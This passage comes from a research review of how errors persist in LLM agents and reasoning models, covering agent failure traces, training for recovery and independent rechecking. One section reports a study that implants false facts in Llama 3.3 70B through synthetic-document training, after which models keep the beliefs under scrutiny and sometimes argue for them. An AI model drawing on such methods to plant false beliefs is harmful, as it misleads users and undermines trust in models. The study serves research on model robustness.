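Pakhomov and colleagues also found that the effect of a message reporting success depended on whether the action had taken effect. They tested this in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. When the action had not taken effect, the task completion rate was 28% after a message reporting success and 45% after one reporting failure. When it had, the rates were 49% and 38%.

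Agents often have evidence of an error but don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the original error in 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a likely reason, which is that later steps reuse an early result as if it were correct, and the agent makes local repairs without rechecking its assumptions. Because all 95 runs failed, they can't show how often agents catch such errors.

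Plausibility also affects whether agents notice errors from their tools. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

### False facts that the model has learned

A false premise can also be in a model's memory instead of the text in front of it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, at four levels of plausibility:

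| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

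The study compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude had written. The second, mechanistic editing, directly changed the parameters that link a subject to a fact about it. The third trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

Some tests required estimates several steps removed from the false fact. In one, the false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F), and the model had to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. That budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Prompting and document training both led models to use false facts in such estimates. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact without the others.

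The two successful methods, prompting and document training, differed in how well the false facts held up under scrutiny. Models that had only read a false fact in the prompt often abandoned it when told to answer from first principles or when another model argued against it for four turns. Models that had learned the fact through document training usually kept it in both cases, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. The egregious facts were the exception. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

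Slocum and colleagues trained false facts into the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens with instructions to look for contradictions. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the model's belief in these facts. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F and compared the two temperatures, but it still chose the planted 450 °F. The model rarely changed its answer once it had settled on one early in its reasoning.

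The effect of the training varied by degree with a fact's plausibility. On most tests, the probability that the untrained model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in how well the training instilled a fact. The model's own rating of the fact's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

These results suggest that reasoning has a limited ability to detect false claims that a model was trained on. Training on such a claim changes the knowledge the model would use to check it, so longer reasoning relies on the same false information. A false claim in a prompt leaves that knowledge intact, so the model can find the conflict if it checks the claim.

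### Training models to recover

Tsui's results suggest that recovering from errors is at least partly a skill that training can improve. Several methods from 2026 start the model from reasoning that has already gone wrong.

*Reflective Recovery* (2026) does this with ordinary fine-tuning. The model sees a problem x and a flawed opening y, and learns to produce a corrected continuation z of m tokens by minimizing

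L = −Σ log P(z_j | x, y, z_1, …, z_(j−1)), summed over j = 1 to m

The sum covers only the tokens of the correction. If it included the flawed opening, the model would also learn to make the error. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) instead uses pairs of continuations that follow the same wrong step. Training raises the probability of the continuation that corrects the error relative to the one that builds on it.

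Other methods use reinforcement learning to reward the model for recovering from a flawed opening on its own. The right length for the opening is hard to choose, because the model learns little if it never recovers or nearly always does. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses problems the model almost always solves and starts it from the opening of one of its rare failed attempts. One version picks the length at which the model recovers about half the time. *DenoiseRL* (2026) adjusts the length for each problem as the model improves, and reports consistent gains in reasoning and interactive tasks. In its experiments, wrong openings from a weaker model worked better than the model's own errors or random noise.

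The failure-prefix study's recovery test is unusually relevant because it uses natural errors on problems the models can solve. The researchers took 131 questions that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They cut one of each model's wrong solutions at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each point. They report that their training improved recovery from early mistakes.

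*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the same idea to safety. It stores the beginnings of responses in which the model's reasoning became unsafe, restarts the model from them, and rewards it for returning to a safe answer.

Training can also reduce the number of errors that enter the history. Wang, An and colleagues rewarded agents for the share of their tool calls that worked, as well as for success on the task. Qwen3-8B then succeeded on 41.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 31.2% when they rewarded success alone. Among runs that still contained an error, success rose from 21.0% to 52.4%. But fewer errors do not always mean better recovery. In one of the visual tasks, the smaller model did worse after an error than it had with the simpler reward.

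### Recomputing a result independently

A different remedy is to work out a result again without looking at the first attempt. The gain depends on how often the second attempt repeats the first one's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt is wrong 20% of the time. If two wrong attempts give the same answer in 10% of cases, 0.6% of matching answers are wrong, and this rises to 3.6% if they give the same answer in 60% of cases.

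Reasoning appears to make independent wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from otherwise identical models with reasoning mode on and off. Two independent wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Reasoning usually makes models more accurate, so agreement may still be a good sign overall, but it is less useful for detecting the errors that remain. Weighting answers by confidence did not improve on a simple majority vote in any of the 280 attempts.

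A check is more independent if it uses different evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study of systems that approve payments, in which the monitors were reliably fooled only when they shared a source. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources blocked 0.9% of legitimate payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a milder separation, in which the model reviews its work in a new session, where it looks like someone else's. This might reduce the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured, although the blind spot is already small in reasoning models.

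Checking has a cost that the formula at the start leaves out, since a checker can also "correct" a step that was right. If it spoils a correct step with probability f, the chance of a correct result becomes

(1 − e(1 − d) − (1 − e)f)^n

If one step in a hundred is wrong, and a checker detects 90% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps (f = 1%), a 100-step task succeeds 33% of the time, compared with 37% without checking. Checking raises the success rate only if it spoils fewer than about 0.9% of correct steps. GPT-6 Luna's false alarm rate on recalculated results is 12%, so applying its corrections automatically at every step would ruin almost any long calculation. It is safer to treat a disagreement as a reason to look for further evidence, and to recompute only at a few points where someone can verify the value, as in Zhao's restart from the correct 24th step.
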